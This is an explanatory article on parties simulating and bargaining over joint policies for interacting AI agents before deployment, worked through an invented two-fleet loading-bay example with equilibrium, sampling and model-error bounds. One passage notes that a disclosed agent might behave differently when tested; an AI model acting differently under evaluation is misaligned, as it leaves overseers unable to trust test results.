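# Agreeing on joint policies by simulation before deployment

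## The proposal and the terms it uses

Agreeing on joint policies by simulation is a procedure for parties whose AI systems will interact. Before deploying the systems, the parties try out combinations of behaviour in a model of the environment, compare what each party would get, and bargain over which combination to deploy. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sketches the procedure as one worked example in a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies how powerful AI systems might come into harmful conflict. Most parts of the procedure are older than the agenda. Economists have studied formulas for dividing the gains from a bargain since John Nash's work in 1950, and the idea that a threat of punishment can hold an agreement together is standard in the theory of repeated games.

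### Why separately built agents may not fit together

In this literature, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes and then acts. When two agents share an environment, the best behaviour for one usually depends on what the other does. For example, driving on the left is a good rule only where everyone else does it. A developer who designs an agent independently therefore has to guess how the other agents it meets will behave.

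The mismatch between two agents' policies can be very simple. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. Neither rule is foolish on its own, but together they prevent the agents from reaching a price that suits both sides, even though one may well exist.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found the same kind of failure in commercial language models. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching on a light, which uses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a payoff of 1 or less.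 The light is a perfect signal if both players attach the same meaning to it. In one recorded episode, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, took "on" to mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Each had reasoned that its own convention was the natural one. When different models played together, they scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. Newer models are not clearly better. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2.

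Hayler and colleagues then put the same short text of coordination principles into both players' prompts, and the agents consistently removed the wall and received the payoff of 5. A pair that could agree beforehand on what the light means would get 10. So in this game, agreeing on the specific behaviour is worth twice as much as agreeing on a general principle. Agreement is also easiest in this kind of game, because both players receive the same payoff and have no conflicting interests.

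Agreeing on joint policies before deployment is meant for cases where the agents' first mistakes could do serious harm or spread quickly. Where mistakes do little harm and the encounter repeats, agents could often sort things out after they meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that a failure among interacting agents can cascade faster than a human can intervene. They also found, in talks with industry, that systems in which agents coordinate by design were still rare in mid-2026, so the procedure is mostly meant for a situation that is not yet common.

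Clifton gives a starker example of what parties can lose by acting to find out what happens. Two countries dispute a territory worth $d$ to each. The first would win a war with probability $p$, and each side would lose $c$ by fighting. Their expected payoffs from war are $pd - c$ and $(1-p)d - c$. If both trust a war simulator in which the first country wins with probability $p$, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Their expected payoffs are then $pd$ and $(1-p)d$, so each is better off by $c$. This gain depends on both countries accepting the simulator's odds and on the loser handing over the territory, and these two conditions also cause trouble in bargaining over policies.

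### An example: two fleets and one loading bay

The following example and its figures are invented. Two firms each run a fleet of robots, and both fleets have to use the same loading bay. Each fleet counts as one agent. Each firm is an overseer (often called a "principal" in other sources), meaning the person, organisation or system that decides which policy an agent gets.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each thing it may observe. For example, part of a robot's policy might be to hold back for two minutes if the bay is free and the other fleet has a robot waiting. A joint policy is a set of policies, one for each agent. The firms are considering four joint policies.

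| Joint policy | Use of the bay | Value for fleet 1, per day | Value for fleet 2, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fleet 1 always has priority | 100 | 30 |
| B | The fleets share, on terms a little better for fleet 1 than C | 70 | 50 |
| C | The fleets share, on terms a little better for fleet 2 than B | 63 | 54 |
| D | Fleet 2 always has priority | 30 | 80 |
| No agreement | Each fleet does as it likes | 20 | 10 |

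The value of a joint policy to a party is the payoff that the party expects if both agents follow it. With $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the two policies, the values are $V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $V_2(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Both policies appear in both expressions, since what fleet 1 earns depends on what fleet 2 does. There is more than one way to add up payoffs over time. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a discounted sum,

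$$V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i^t\right],$$

where $r_i^t$ is party $i$'s reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, use the long-run average instead, and the daily figures in the table are averages of that sort.

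The last row is the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get if they reach no agreement. Clifton mentions two ways to quantify it. One is the security value, the most that a party can guarantee itself however the other behaves; for fleet 1 this is $\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. The other is an estimate of what the party would get if both agents learned independently. The two can differ greatly, because fleet 1's security value allows for fleet 2 parking across the entrance out of spite, whereas the independent-learning estimate assumes only that each fleet makes its own deliveries.

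All four joint policies are better for both firms than the disagreement point. Firm 1 does worst under D, where it gets 30 instead of 20, and firm 2 does worst under A, where it gets 30 instead of 10. Both firms therefore have a reason to agree on one of the four. But they rank the policies in opposite orders, A, B, C, D for firm 1 and D, C, B, A for firm 2, so any move from one policy to another helps one firm and hurts the other.

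The table does not show whether an agreement would last. Judging that requires the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which neither party can gain by changing only its own policy. The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clifton's version, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Option A might have the same weakness as mutual cooperation. Firm 2 could promise to give way and then let its robots push in during the busy hour, and whether it gains from this depends on what firm 1 would do next.

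It is also not enough for each policy to belong to an equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and Clifton and Riché point out that overseers who each pick one independently may do badly, because their policies can belong to different equilibria.

### Clifton's sketch in five steps

Clifton's example has two agents. At each moment, each agent receives an observation, takes the action that its policy gives for that observation, and receives a reward. Before this happens, the agents or their overseers can choose the policies.

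1. The parties simulate. They run candidate policies in a model, that is, a representation of the environment, of the agents' behaviour and of their payoffs, and they estimate $V_1$ and $V_2$ for each combination.
2. They agree on a welfare function $w$, a formula that turns the two values into one score. The simplest adds them; others come from bargaining solutions such as Nash's, which multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point.
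3. They look for the joint policy with the highest score, $(\pi_1^C, \pi_2^C) = \arg\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} w(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and deploy it. The superscript $C$ stands for "cooperative".
4. Each agent watches for deviations. It applies a switching rule, a test on what it has observed so far, which tells it when to stop cooperating.
5. An agent that detects a deviation changes to a punishment policy, whose purpose is to make deviating unprofitable in the first place.

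The last two steps address the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The joint policy with the best score may not be an equilibrium by itself, but it can become part of one if each party expects to lose more from being punished than it would gain by deviating.

In the sketch, the parties bargain over the formula and then adopt the policies that maximise it. This is simpler than bargaining over policies one by one, and it lets the parties appeal to a principle of fairness, but it probably does not remove the conflict of interest. If the firms have already seen the table when they discuss the formula, each can work out which formula selects the option it prefers, so their argument about fairness is partly about who gets the bay.

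Clifton presents this as a sketch and says that the methods it draws on assume only two players and complete information, meaning that neither party knows anything relevant, such as its own true payoffs, that the other does not. The example also assumes a model, with no step in which the parties agree on one. Later work on collaborative game specification addresses this gap. The example also goes straight from choosing the policies to watching for deviations, so neither party has any assurance at the start that the other has installed the policy they both tested.

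### Whether the agents or their overseers bargain

Clifton writes of "the agents (or their overseers)" as if little hung on the difference. In practice it changes a good deal.

If the two firms do the bargaining, they can take weeks, have outsiders inspect the model, and sign a contract. But their negotiators may not follow the theory, and Clifton does not expect human overseers to use rational bargaining strategies systematically. Subjects in bargaining experiments often settle on divisions other than those the standard solutions recommend. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal, people regularly refuse splits they find unfair. A firm might likewise reject option A as unfair, although it beats no agreement by 20 a day.

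The principals may also choose something other than a fixed policy, since many agents could go on learning after deployment. For that case, Clifton and Riché describe a "learning game", in which each principal submits a learning algorithm, a rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the policy to use next. Values are then assigned to pairs of learning algorithms. This makes simulation harder, because a test that covers only the first day's policy can miss how the policy has changed by the hundredth day.

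Agents that bargain for themselves can do so quickly and repeat the process with every new counterpart, which would suit an environment where a fleet meets a different rival each week. But an agent bargains according to a policy that somebody gave it, so the overseer must still choose how it bargains and what it treats as a fair result. Stastny and colleagues worry about this setting, in which two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them, build in different welfare functions, and deploy them without coordinating. The systems may then fail to cooperate even if each welfare function is defensible.

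Present agents also may not be able to carry out what they agree. *CooperBench* (2026), which tested pairs of coding agents, found that even after telling each other their plans, agents struggled to keep their commitments and to anticipate what their partners would do. The results date from January 2026, and newer models may be more reliable.

### Single actions, policies and shared goals

Instead of agreeing on joint policies, the firms could bargain robot by robot over who enters the bay next. Each decision would be easy to understand, and its effects could be foreseen without an elaborate model. But the firms would have to negotiate all day, and every decision would have a winner and a loser.

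A policy can let the parties take turns getting the better outcome. Stastny and colleagues use a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but differ over which. They get 3 and 2 if both choose Bach, 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. In a single round, one player has to accept the worse deal. Over many rounds, a joint policy can alternate between the concerts and give each player 2.5 on average. The players can get the same average by following a coin toss they can both see. A policy can also include a response to the other party's misconduct, which a single action cannot. But a policy covers situations that have not arisen yet, so the parties need a model to judge how it would do in them.

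The procedure also differs from training several agents together for one shared goal. In that case every agent receives the same reward, and the standard method, self-play, trains each agent alongside the partners it will have when deployed. The agents have no need to bargain, because whatever is better for one is better for all. If a single company owned both fleets, it could add the two value columns in the table and choose the option with the largest total.

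Stastny and colleagues distinguish pure coordination problems from bargaining problems using Pareto-optimal outcomes, those from which no party can gain without another losing. A game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria is a pure coordination problem if the parties have identical preferences over those equilibria, and a bargaining problem if their preferences conflict. The game with the cat and the dog is a pure coordination problem. The loading bay is a bargaining problem, provided that the firms can make their options binding.

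*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, defines ad hoc teamwork as collaboration with new teammates without prior coordination, and zero-shot coordination as the special case in which the agents also cannot adapt to each other. As Hayler and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination, developers may still agree beforehand on a learning rule that is not specific to the game. Clifton's parties can discuss the particular environment their agents will enter and agree on what each agent will do there, but they do not share a reward.

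## Building the model and judging whether it is accurate enough

### What the model has to contain

To fill in a table like the one for the loading bay, the firms have to model how the environment responds, what each party values and, for some of the rows, how the other agent will behave.

The environment is usually the easiest of these to measure. The firms can time how long a robot takes to cross the yard, count how often a pallet jams the entrance, and look up how many orders arrive on a Friday. But their records contain nothing about effects that only appear under arrangements nobody has tried. For example, fleet 1's robots might queue back into the road if fleet 2 always had priority.

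The model also has to convert events in the yard into payoffs. A late pallet of frozen fish may cost firm 2 far more than a late pallet of paper, and probably only firm 2 knows how much. Simple payoff functions are convenient but leave a lot out. *NegotiationGym* (2025), which presents a simulation environment for negotiating language-model agents, bases payoffs on price alone in its case study and acknowledges that real preferences may cover many other things. A firm might also deliberately misreport its payoffs, which makes it harder for the parties to accept a common model.

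How much the firms need to know about each other's behaviour depends on the row. Under options A to D, each fleet's policy is part of the proposal, so the firms can run the policies if they disclose them. The "no agreement" row has no proposed policies, so firm 1 has to predict what fleet 2 would do if the talks failed, and firm 2 might well change its robots' behaviour at that point. If the fleets already share the bay without an agreement, past earnings are a good first estimate for this row. The firms also need predictions if one of them keeps its policy secret, if an agent keeps learning after deployment, or if they want to know what a deviation would lead to.

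### Getting a model of the other agent

One way to predict an agent is to count how often it has responded in each way to each situation, and turn the counts into probabilities. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022) do this in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*. In the game, two players each demand part of a sum of money at the same time. If the demands fit within the sum, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 coins, so that a player can demand from 1 to 9, and the learning player starts with a count of 1 for each demand. If it has then seen the opponent demand 5 coins three times and 6 coins once in some situation, it estimates the probability of another 5 in that situation at $(1+3)/(9+4)$, or about 31%.

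This method treats the opponent's way of responding as fixed, so it can go wrong against an opponent that is also learning. It also needs situations to recur, but in a negotiation held in ordinary language, hardly any message appears twice.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by having a language model read the earlier negotiations, summarise how the opponent tends to act, and then play the opponent. In one of the paper's games, a seller whose costs are 43 negotiates with a buyer who can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. The same two agents play repeatedly. At each turn, the learning agent drafts five possible moves, plays each one out to the end of the negotiation against the simulated opponent, and makes the move with the highest simulated reward.

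The method seems to help. Liu and colleagues compared it with four simpler methods on Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, all now old models. It had the highest average improvement in 11 of 12 comparisons, although some of its leads were far smaller than the margins of error. The simulated opponent also became better at identifying the best move as the history grew. But having the history was not enough by itself, because when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 negotiations and could see the full record, their results mostly stayed flat.

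Liu and colleagues instruct the simulated opponent to respond in the way that favours the learning agent when it is unsure. In a repeated game, this optimism encourages the agent to try ambitious offers, and it soon learns from real refusals which ones were too ambitious. Firms choosing a policy before deployment would get no such correction, so the optimism would inflate their estimates. Also, when both negotiators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues simulated the opponent with a smaller model, Flash-Lite, because they worried that an agent modelling itself could introduce bias. The same bias could affect a firm that uses a copy of its own agent to simulate its rival's.

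A model learned from observation is least reliable in situations the observations don't cover. The observations of fleet 2 come from days when both fleets chose their own actions, so they may be a poor guide to what fleet 2 does once fleet 1 gives way every time.

The other party could instead hand over its agent's policy or code. The recipient could then run the agent in situations that have never occurred and so could not have been observed. But code alone may not determine behaviour. *NegotiationGym* ran its simulations only on GPT-4o and expects other language models to behave quite differently, so the other party would also have to disclose the exact model and settings. Disclosure would also reveal trade secrets and perhaps the lowest offer the agent would accept. The recipient would still have to consider whether the agent behaves differently when tested.

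A shared simulator avoids some of this disclosure. Each firm submits its agent, the simulator runs the two together, and the firms see only the results. Both firms must trust the host with their agents and accept the environment model.

If none of these methods produces a single convincing model, the parties can use several. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda on agents that manage buildings, proposes a testbed for negotiations between landlords and tenants. Some simulated participants would be rational and others would behave more like real people, and the testbed would report results across the whole set of assumptions. Firm 1 could similarly simulate the breakdown of talks with a patient fleet 2 and with a pushy one. It might then put its disagreement value between 12 and 26, a range that is harder to work with than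 the single figure of 20 but better reflects the firm's uncertainty.

### Planning with learned models of teammates

An earlier experiment tested learned models on agents with no conflict of interest. *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2020) simulated robots cleaning a factory floor. Each robot planned separately by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible futures in a simulator and simulates more often the actions that have done well so far. To play out a future, a robot has to assume something about what its teammates will do. At first, the robots assumed that their teammates followed a simple hand-written rule, which was wrong because the teammates were also planning by tree search.

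Czechowski and Oliehoek corrected the assumption in rounds. They ran the team, recorded what each robot did in each state, and trained neural networks to imitate the robots. They put these networks into one robot's simulator so that the robot could adapt. Then they ran the team again and updated a different robot.

With two robots and eight pieces of litter, the original team collected 5.5 pieces on average. Each robot expected the other to deal with the larger piles and went for the single pieces. After one robot learned what the other actually did, the average rose to 7.9. A team of four robots also came close to the best possible result on a larger map with 22 pieces. However, Czechowski and Oliehoek deliberately chose maps where coordination was difficult. They say that on more ordinary maps, robots that plan by tree search and predict their teammates with the hand-written rule are already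 close to optimal.

They also prove that the process ends in a Nash equilibrium, under four conditions:

- All robots receive the same reward.
- Each robot searches long enough to find its best response to the policies it assumes.
- The networks copy the other robots' policies perfectly.
- Only one robot updates at a time.

Because all the robots receive the same reward, a robot that improves its own result also improves the team's. The team's value therefore never falls from one round to the next. The number of policies is finite, so the process must eventually stop, and it can stop only where no robot can do better by changing alone. That equilibrium may still be worse for every robot than another one. If two robots update at the same time, each adapts to a policy that the other is replacing, and this can continue forever.

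In practice the copies are imperfect. When new litter appeared at random, the team improved for up to three rounds, but further rounds sometimes made it worse. Czechowski and Oliehoek attribute this to imperfect learning in such a random environment.

The loading bay example does not meet the condition about rewards. If fleet 2 gives way, fleet 1's best response may be to occupy the bay all day, which helps fleet 1 but hurts fleet 2. Letting the fleets take turns to adapt therefore does not tend to raise both fleets' values. The firms can still use learned models to estimate what each option is worth, but they have to settle the conflict by bargaining.

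### Testing proposals in a digital twin

Several recent systems for managing mobile networks combine simulation with bargaining. Their agents test each proposal in a digital twin, a simulator of one particular installation that is continually updated with live measurements.

*LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two language-model agents divide bandwidth and computing capacity between two services. One service can tolerate delays of up to 50 milliseconds and the other only 10. Each agent has a private digital twin, which simulates many possible delays for a proposed division. The agent then accepts the proposal or makes a counter-offer, for up to five rounds. In 200 simulated negotiations between agents that judged proposals by the average delay, the stricter service exceeded its limit 11 times. When the agents judged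 proposals by the worst simulated delays, neither service exceeded its limit. These cautious agents saved less energy, mostly between 2% and 15%, compared with 26% to 30% for the agents that used the average.

Both kinds of agent used a twin, so the experiment compares two ways of reading a simulation and does not test whether simulating helps. The cautious agents also aimed for 80% of the permitted delay, and this safety margin may explain part of their success. For the agents that looked at averages, Chergui and colleagues report a 99.999th percentile delay of 7.4 milliseconds on the stricter service, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Delays above 10 milliseconds should then be rarer than one in 100,000, yet they count 11 breaches in 200 negotiations.

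*AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for networks that belong to several operators. An agent for safety-critical vehicle traffic bargains with an agent for ordinary data, again for at most five rounds. When the vehicle agent looked at the worst simulated delays, extreme delays for ordinary data fell from about 77 to 49 milliseconds. Median energy savings rose from roughly 3.5% to over 5.5%, whereas caution had reduced savings in the 2025 experiment. The effect of caution on energy savings therefore seems to depend heavily on the setup.

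These agents bargain while the network is running, so their digital twins have to be fast. For buildings, *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* rules out full physics models because they are too slow to check each action before it takes effect. Simplified models are fast enough but introduce errors. Firms that bargain before deployment have more time, so they can use a slower, more accurate model.

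Chergui and colleagues also wanted their agents to know how far to trust the twin. Their confidence score is

$$C = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the simulated delays and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The score is high when the runs give similar results. But a twin that is wrong in the same way every time also gives similar results, so the score measures how much the runs vary and tells the agents little about whether the twin is right.

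### How many runs are enough

To estimate the values of option B, the firms simulate a day on which both fleets follow it, note what each fleet earns, repeat this with different orders and delays, and take the averages. Let $\hat V$ be the average for one fleet, $V^M$ the value in the model (the average over infinitely many runs) and $V$ the real value. The total error then has two parts:

$$\hat V - V = (\hat V - V^M) + (V^M - V).$$

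The first part is sampling noise, which shrinks as the firms add runs. The second is model error, which does not.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling noise. If the runs are independent and every payoff lies in a range of width $R$, then after $n$ runs

$$P\left(|\hat V - V^M| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{R^2}\right).$$

Suppose that a fleet's daily payoff always lies between 0 and 100. (Fleet 1 then has to earn the full 100 every day under option A, which is plausible if nothing ever holds it up.) The four joint policies have eight values between them, and the firms want all eight estimates to be within 3 points. The chance that at least one estimate misses is no greater than the sum of the eight separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. So the firms need

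$$16\exp\left(-\frac{2n \cdot 3^2}{100^2}\right) \le 0.05,$$

which gives $n \approx 3{,}200$ runs per joint policy for 95% confidence. Adding the two disagreement values raises this only to about 3,330. Halving the permitted error, on the other hand, takes four times as many runs.

The inequality is conservative because it uses only the range of the payoffs. If a fleet's daily earnings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the usual normal approximation would require about 85 runs.

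Rare events take many more runs to measure. In Carballo González and colleagues' study, the vehicle agent tries to control the worst 0.001% of delays, but its twin simulates only 100 runs per assessment. The chance that any of those runs falls in that range is about one in a thousand, and the agent would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one such case. Its caution may still have improved the allocations, but the runs could not have measured the delays it was trying to control. If the firms care about a pile-up in the bay that happens once a year, 85 simulated days will probably not include one.

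Suppose the model makes fleet 1's robots slightly too quick, so that fleet 1's value under B is 70 in the model but 67 in reality. After 3,200 runs, the firms' estimate will be around 70, give or take 3, which just about includes the true value. After 320,000 runs, it will be 70, give or take 0.3, so the firms will have used a hundred times as much computation to become confident in the wrong number.

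### How small modelling errors add up

A model can be nearly right at each step and still be badly wrong about a whole day. The simulation lemma, due to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, gives an upper bound on that error. It has several versions, and the one for a fixed number of steps is the easiest to derive.

Suppose that at each step the model's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by at most $\delta$. (More exactly, $\delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event.) Then it is possible to pair a simulated run with a real one so that, as long as they have been identical so far, they stay identical at the next step with probability at least $1-\delta$. They are identical for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. If they do separate, the payoffs can differ by at most the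 full range $R$. So

$$|V^M - V| \le R\left[1 - (1-\delta)^H\right] \le RH\delta.$$

With payoffs between 0 and 100, the largest possible error in a value is as follows.

| Error per step ($\delta$) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.0003 | 3.0 points | 25.9 points |
| 0.001 | 9.5 points | 63.2 points |
| 0.01 | 63.4 points | nearly 100 points |

If a day at the bay has 100 steps, the model can be off by at most 0.03 percentage points per step without the firms losing their guarantee of 3 points.

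For the discounted sum, let $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest error in the reward at any step and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, with no reward below zero. Then

$$|V^M - V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

An error in the rewards can recur at every step, which explains the single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. An error in predicting what happens next can also recur at every step, and each time it can affect all later rewards, so the factor appears twice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100. A reward error of 0.01 per step then adds at most 1 point, whereas $\delta = 0.001$ can add as much as 9.9 points. Mistakes about how the bay works can therefore matter much more than mistakes of similar size about what a delivery is worth.

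The same reasoning applies to errors about the other agent. Liu and colleagues prove that if the simulated opponent's probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon_h$ at its turn $h$, the error in the learning agent's value is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_h$, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a ten-turn negotiation where the opponent has five turns, an error of at most 0.02 at each of those five would put the value off by at most 0.1. The condition is strict because the probabilities must be this accurate at every point the negotiation could reach, including points that no past negotiation reached.

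These bounds all describe the worst case, in which a single wrong prediction turns a perfect day into a worthless one. In most yards, a robot that arrives a minute later than predicted delays the work by a minute, and the predicted and actual runs soon look alike again. In others, one badly placed robot blocks the entrance until somebody fetches it. The lemma covers both kinds of yard, so firms that know their yard recovers quickly can reasonably expect much smaller errors than those in the table.

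A bound can also be too loose to use. In *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) study agents that retest a proposal in a twin until it complies with a limit on delays. Chergui and colleagues measure the mismatch between the twin's predictions and reality with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, and show that the mismatch adds at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ to the probability of a breach. With a $D$ of 0.02, that probability could be up to 10 percentage points higher. The agents also consult a shared memory of past negotiations, and bias in that memory adds a second term of the same form to the bound. Even for the least biased memory tested, which scored 0.76, this term is 62 percentage points. The researchers concede that the bound is too loose at high levels of bias to serve as a guarantee. Their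 experiments also used a fixed rule in place of a language model.

Their twin computes an upper limit on the probability of a late packet, so it overstates the risk by design. In their tests, it typically overstated the risk by a factor of about 1.8 when the network was heavily loaded and nearly 9 when it was lightly loaded. Overstating risk is the safer error when deciding whether a proposal is safe, but this uneven overstatement distorts comparisons between proposals, making some look worse than others by much more than the real difference. Firms that borrow a model from their safety department should check for this before they bargain over its results.

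### What an error in the values does to an agreement

If the firms can establish that every estimated value is within $e$ of the real one, counting both sampling noise and model error, they can work out how much of what they found in the model also holds in the real world.

Take a joint policy $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ that is a Nash equilibrium in the model, and let firm 1 consider some other policy $\pi_1'$. Then

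$$V_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) \le \hat V_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) + e \le \hat V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) + e \le V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) + 2e.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that firm 1 cannot gain by deviating in the model. So in reality neither firm can gain more than $2e$ by changing only its own policy. A pair of policies with this property is called a $2e$-equilibrium. With an error of 3 points, an agreement that is stable in the model could still let a firm gain up to 6 points a day by deviating in reality.

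By the same argument, a best response to the simulated opponent falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the error, because the simulation can overestimate the chosen policy's value and underestimate the better one's. Liu and colleagues count the summed error only once in their version of this result, which seems to make their bound too tight if total variation distance has its usual meaning.

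The estimates have to be accurate for every deviation, but the firms simulated only the four joint policies in the table, with 3,200 runs of each. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of runs needed for each joint policy grows slowly as more policies are added. For a million joint policies, the firms would need about 10,100 runs of each, roughly three times as many as before, or about ten billion runs in total. Model error is a harder problem. A firm looking for a profitable deviation will consider strange behaviour that the model's builders never had in mind, and the model is likely to be least accurate for that behaviour.

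Whether an agreement benefits a party depends on two estimates, the value of the agreement and the disagreement value. If their errors are at most $e_V$ and $e_d$, then

$$V - d \ge (\hat V - \hat d) - (e_V + e_d),$$

where $d$ is the real disagreement value and $\hat d$ the estimate. The party can be sure of a gain only if the simulated gain exceeds $e_V + e_d$. Under option D, firm 1's simulated gain is 10. With errors of 3 in both estimates, firm 1 is sure to gain at least 4. But what happens without an agreement is usually the hardest thing to predict. If that estimate could be off by 8 points, the combined error would be 11, and firm 1 might be better off refusing D. Option B is much safer, with simulated gains of 50 and 40.

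Choosing between good options requires a far more accurate model than showing that they are better than no agreement. With the figures in the table, the product of the two gains is $50 \times 40 = 2{,}000$ for B and $43 \times 44 = 1{,}892$ for C, so a firm that follows Nash's formula picks B. Suppose again that fleet 1's value under B is overestimated by 3 points and the real figure is 67. The true product for B is then $47 \times 40 = 1{,}880$, and the firm should have picked C. Both firms still do much better than without an agreement. But choosing B instead of C moves 4 points a day from firm 2 to firm 1, so firm 1 has little incentive to look for the mistake.

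If all eight values are uncertain by 3 points, the product for B could be anywhere between 1,739 and 2,279, and the product for C between 1,640 and 2,162. Option A could reach 1,840, so only D, with at most 949, can be ruled out. To be certain that B beats C, the firms would have to know all the values to within about 0.6 points. That would take roughly 80,000 runs per option, which may be feasible, and a model with negligible error of its own, which is much harder to get. When two options are this close, the firms could reasonably stop refining the model and toss a coin to choose between them.

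### Why the best-looking policy tends to disappoint

So far the options have been fixed in advance. In practice, the parties will probably have a computer search thousands of joint policies for the one with the highest score, and the search itself creates an error.

Suppose a firm is choosing among ten joint policies, each really worth 60 to it. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the firm picks the policy with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 64.6, because the highest of ten estimates is usually too high. The average rises to 67.5 with 100 policies and 69.7 with 1,000. Every estimate is unbiased before the firm chooses, but the estimate for the chosen policy is too high on average, and the error grows as the firm compares more policies.

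Real options differ in value, which weakens the effect, because a policy far better than the rest will be chosen without luck. The effect is strongest among nearly equal options, and a thorough search tends to find many of those.

Searching for deviations causes a similar problem. To check whether an agreement is stable, a firm looks for the most profitable deviation it can find in the model. The model is likely to overestimate the profit from that deviation, so a stable agreement may look unstable. A poor search misses deviations that really are profitable, so an unstable agreement may look stable.

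The firms can easily correct for sampling noise by running the chosen policy again with new random orders and delays, and using only the new runs to estimate its value. In the example with 1,000 policies, the average would drop from 69.7 to about 60. This works only if the new runs play no part in choosing the policy. If the firms reject the winner, test the runner-up on the same new scenarios, and continue until a policy scores well, they are using those scenarios to choose.

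A search will also exploit errors in the model, and new runs in the same model cannot reveal them. Suppose the model leaves out the braking distance that robots need when they pass close to each other. The search will then favour policies that send the robots through the entrance nose to tail, because these look very efficient in the model, including in every repeated run.

To catch this kind of error, the firms need models or data that the search did not use. They might commission a second model from a separate team and check whether the chosen policy still does well in it, although two teams can make the same mistake. They might also build the model without the last month's records and check whether it can reproduce them. This does test the environment model, but only for the way the fleets behaved that month. Experiments can have a similar problem. In *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory*,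 Chergui and colleagues rejected a simpler network model partly because it would have made the twin almost identical to the simulated environment, so their experiments could not have shown anything about mismatch between the two.

The most direct test is a trial at the bay itself. If daily earnings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the days are roughly independent, a 30-day trial of the chosen policy would estimate its value to within about 3.6 points at 95% confidence. That is enough to detect an overestimate of 10 points, but not to reliably detect one of 3 points. Collecting as many real days as the 3,200 simulated runs would take almost nine years. A trial also means deploying the policy on a small scale, which is acceptable for delivery robots but may not be for systems whose first mistakes could do serious harm.

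## Getting both parties to accept one model

Even if each firm has built a sensible model of the loading bay, the two may have no agreed table of values to bargain over. They need a common model, meaning one that both accept as the basis for choosing a joint policy. Accuracy alone does not guarantee that both will accept a model, because a firm that distrusts it or dislikes its results can keep using its own.

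### How the same data can lead to different models

Suppose both firms have the same records, in which two robots passed each other in the entrance ten times and a pallet jammed on three of those occasions. Each firm estimates the chance of a jam as Guy and colleagues do, by adding the observed counts to some starting counts. Firm 1 has no experience of such entrances, so it starts from one jam and one clear pass and gets $(3+1)/(10+2)$, or 33%. Firm 2 has run similar bays where jams were rare, so it starts from one jam and nine clear passes and gets $(3+1)/(10+10)$, or 20%. The estimates differ because the firms have different priors, meaning the probabilities they assigned before they saw the data, and not because either firm made a mistake.

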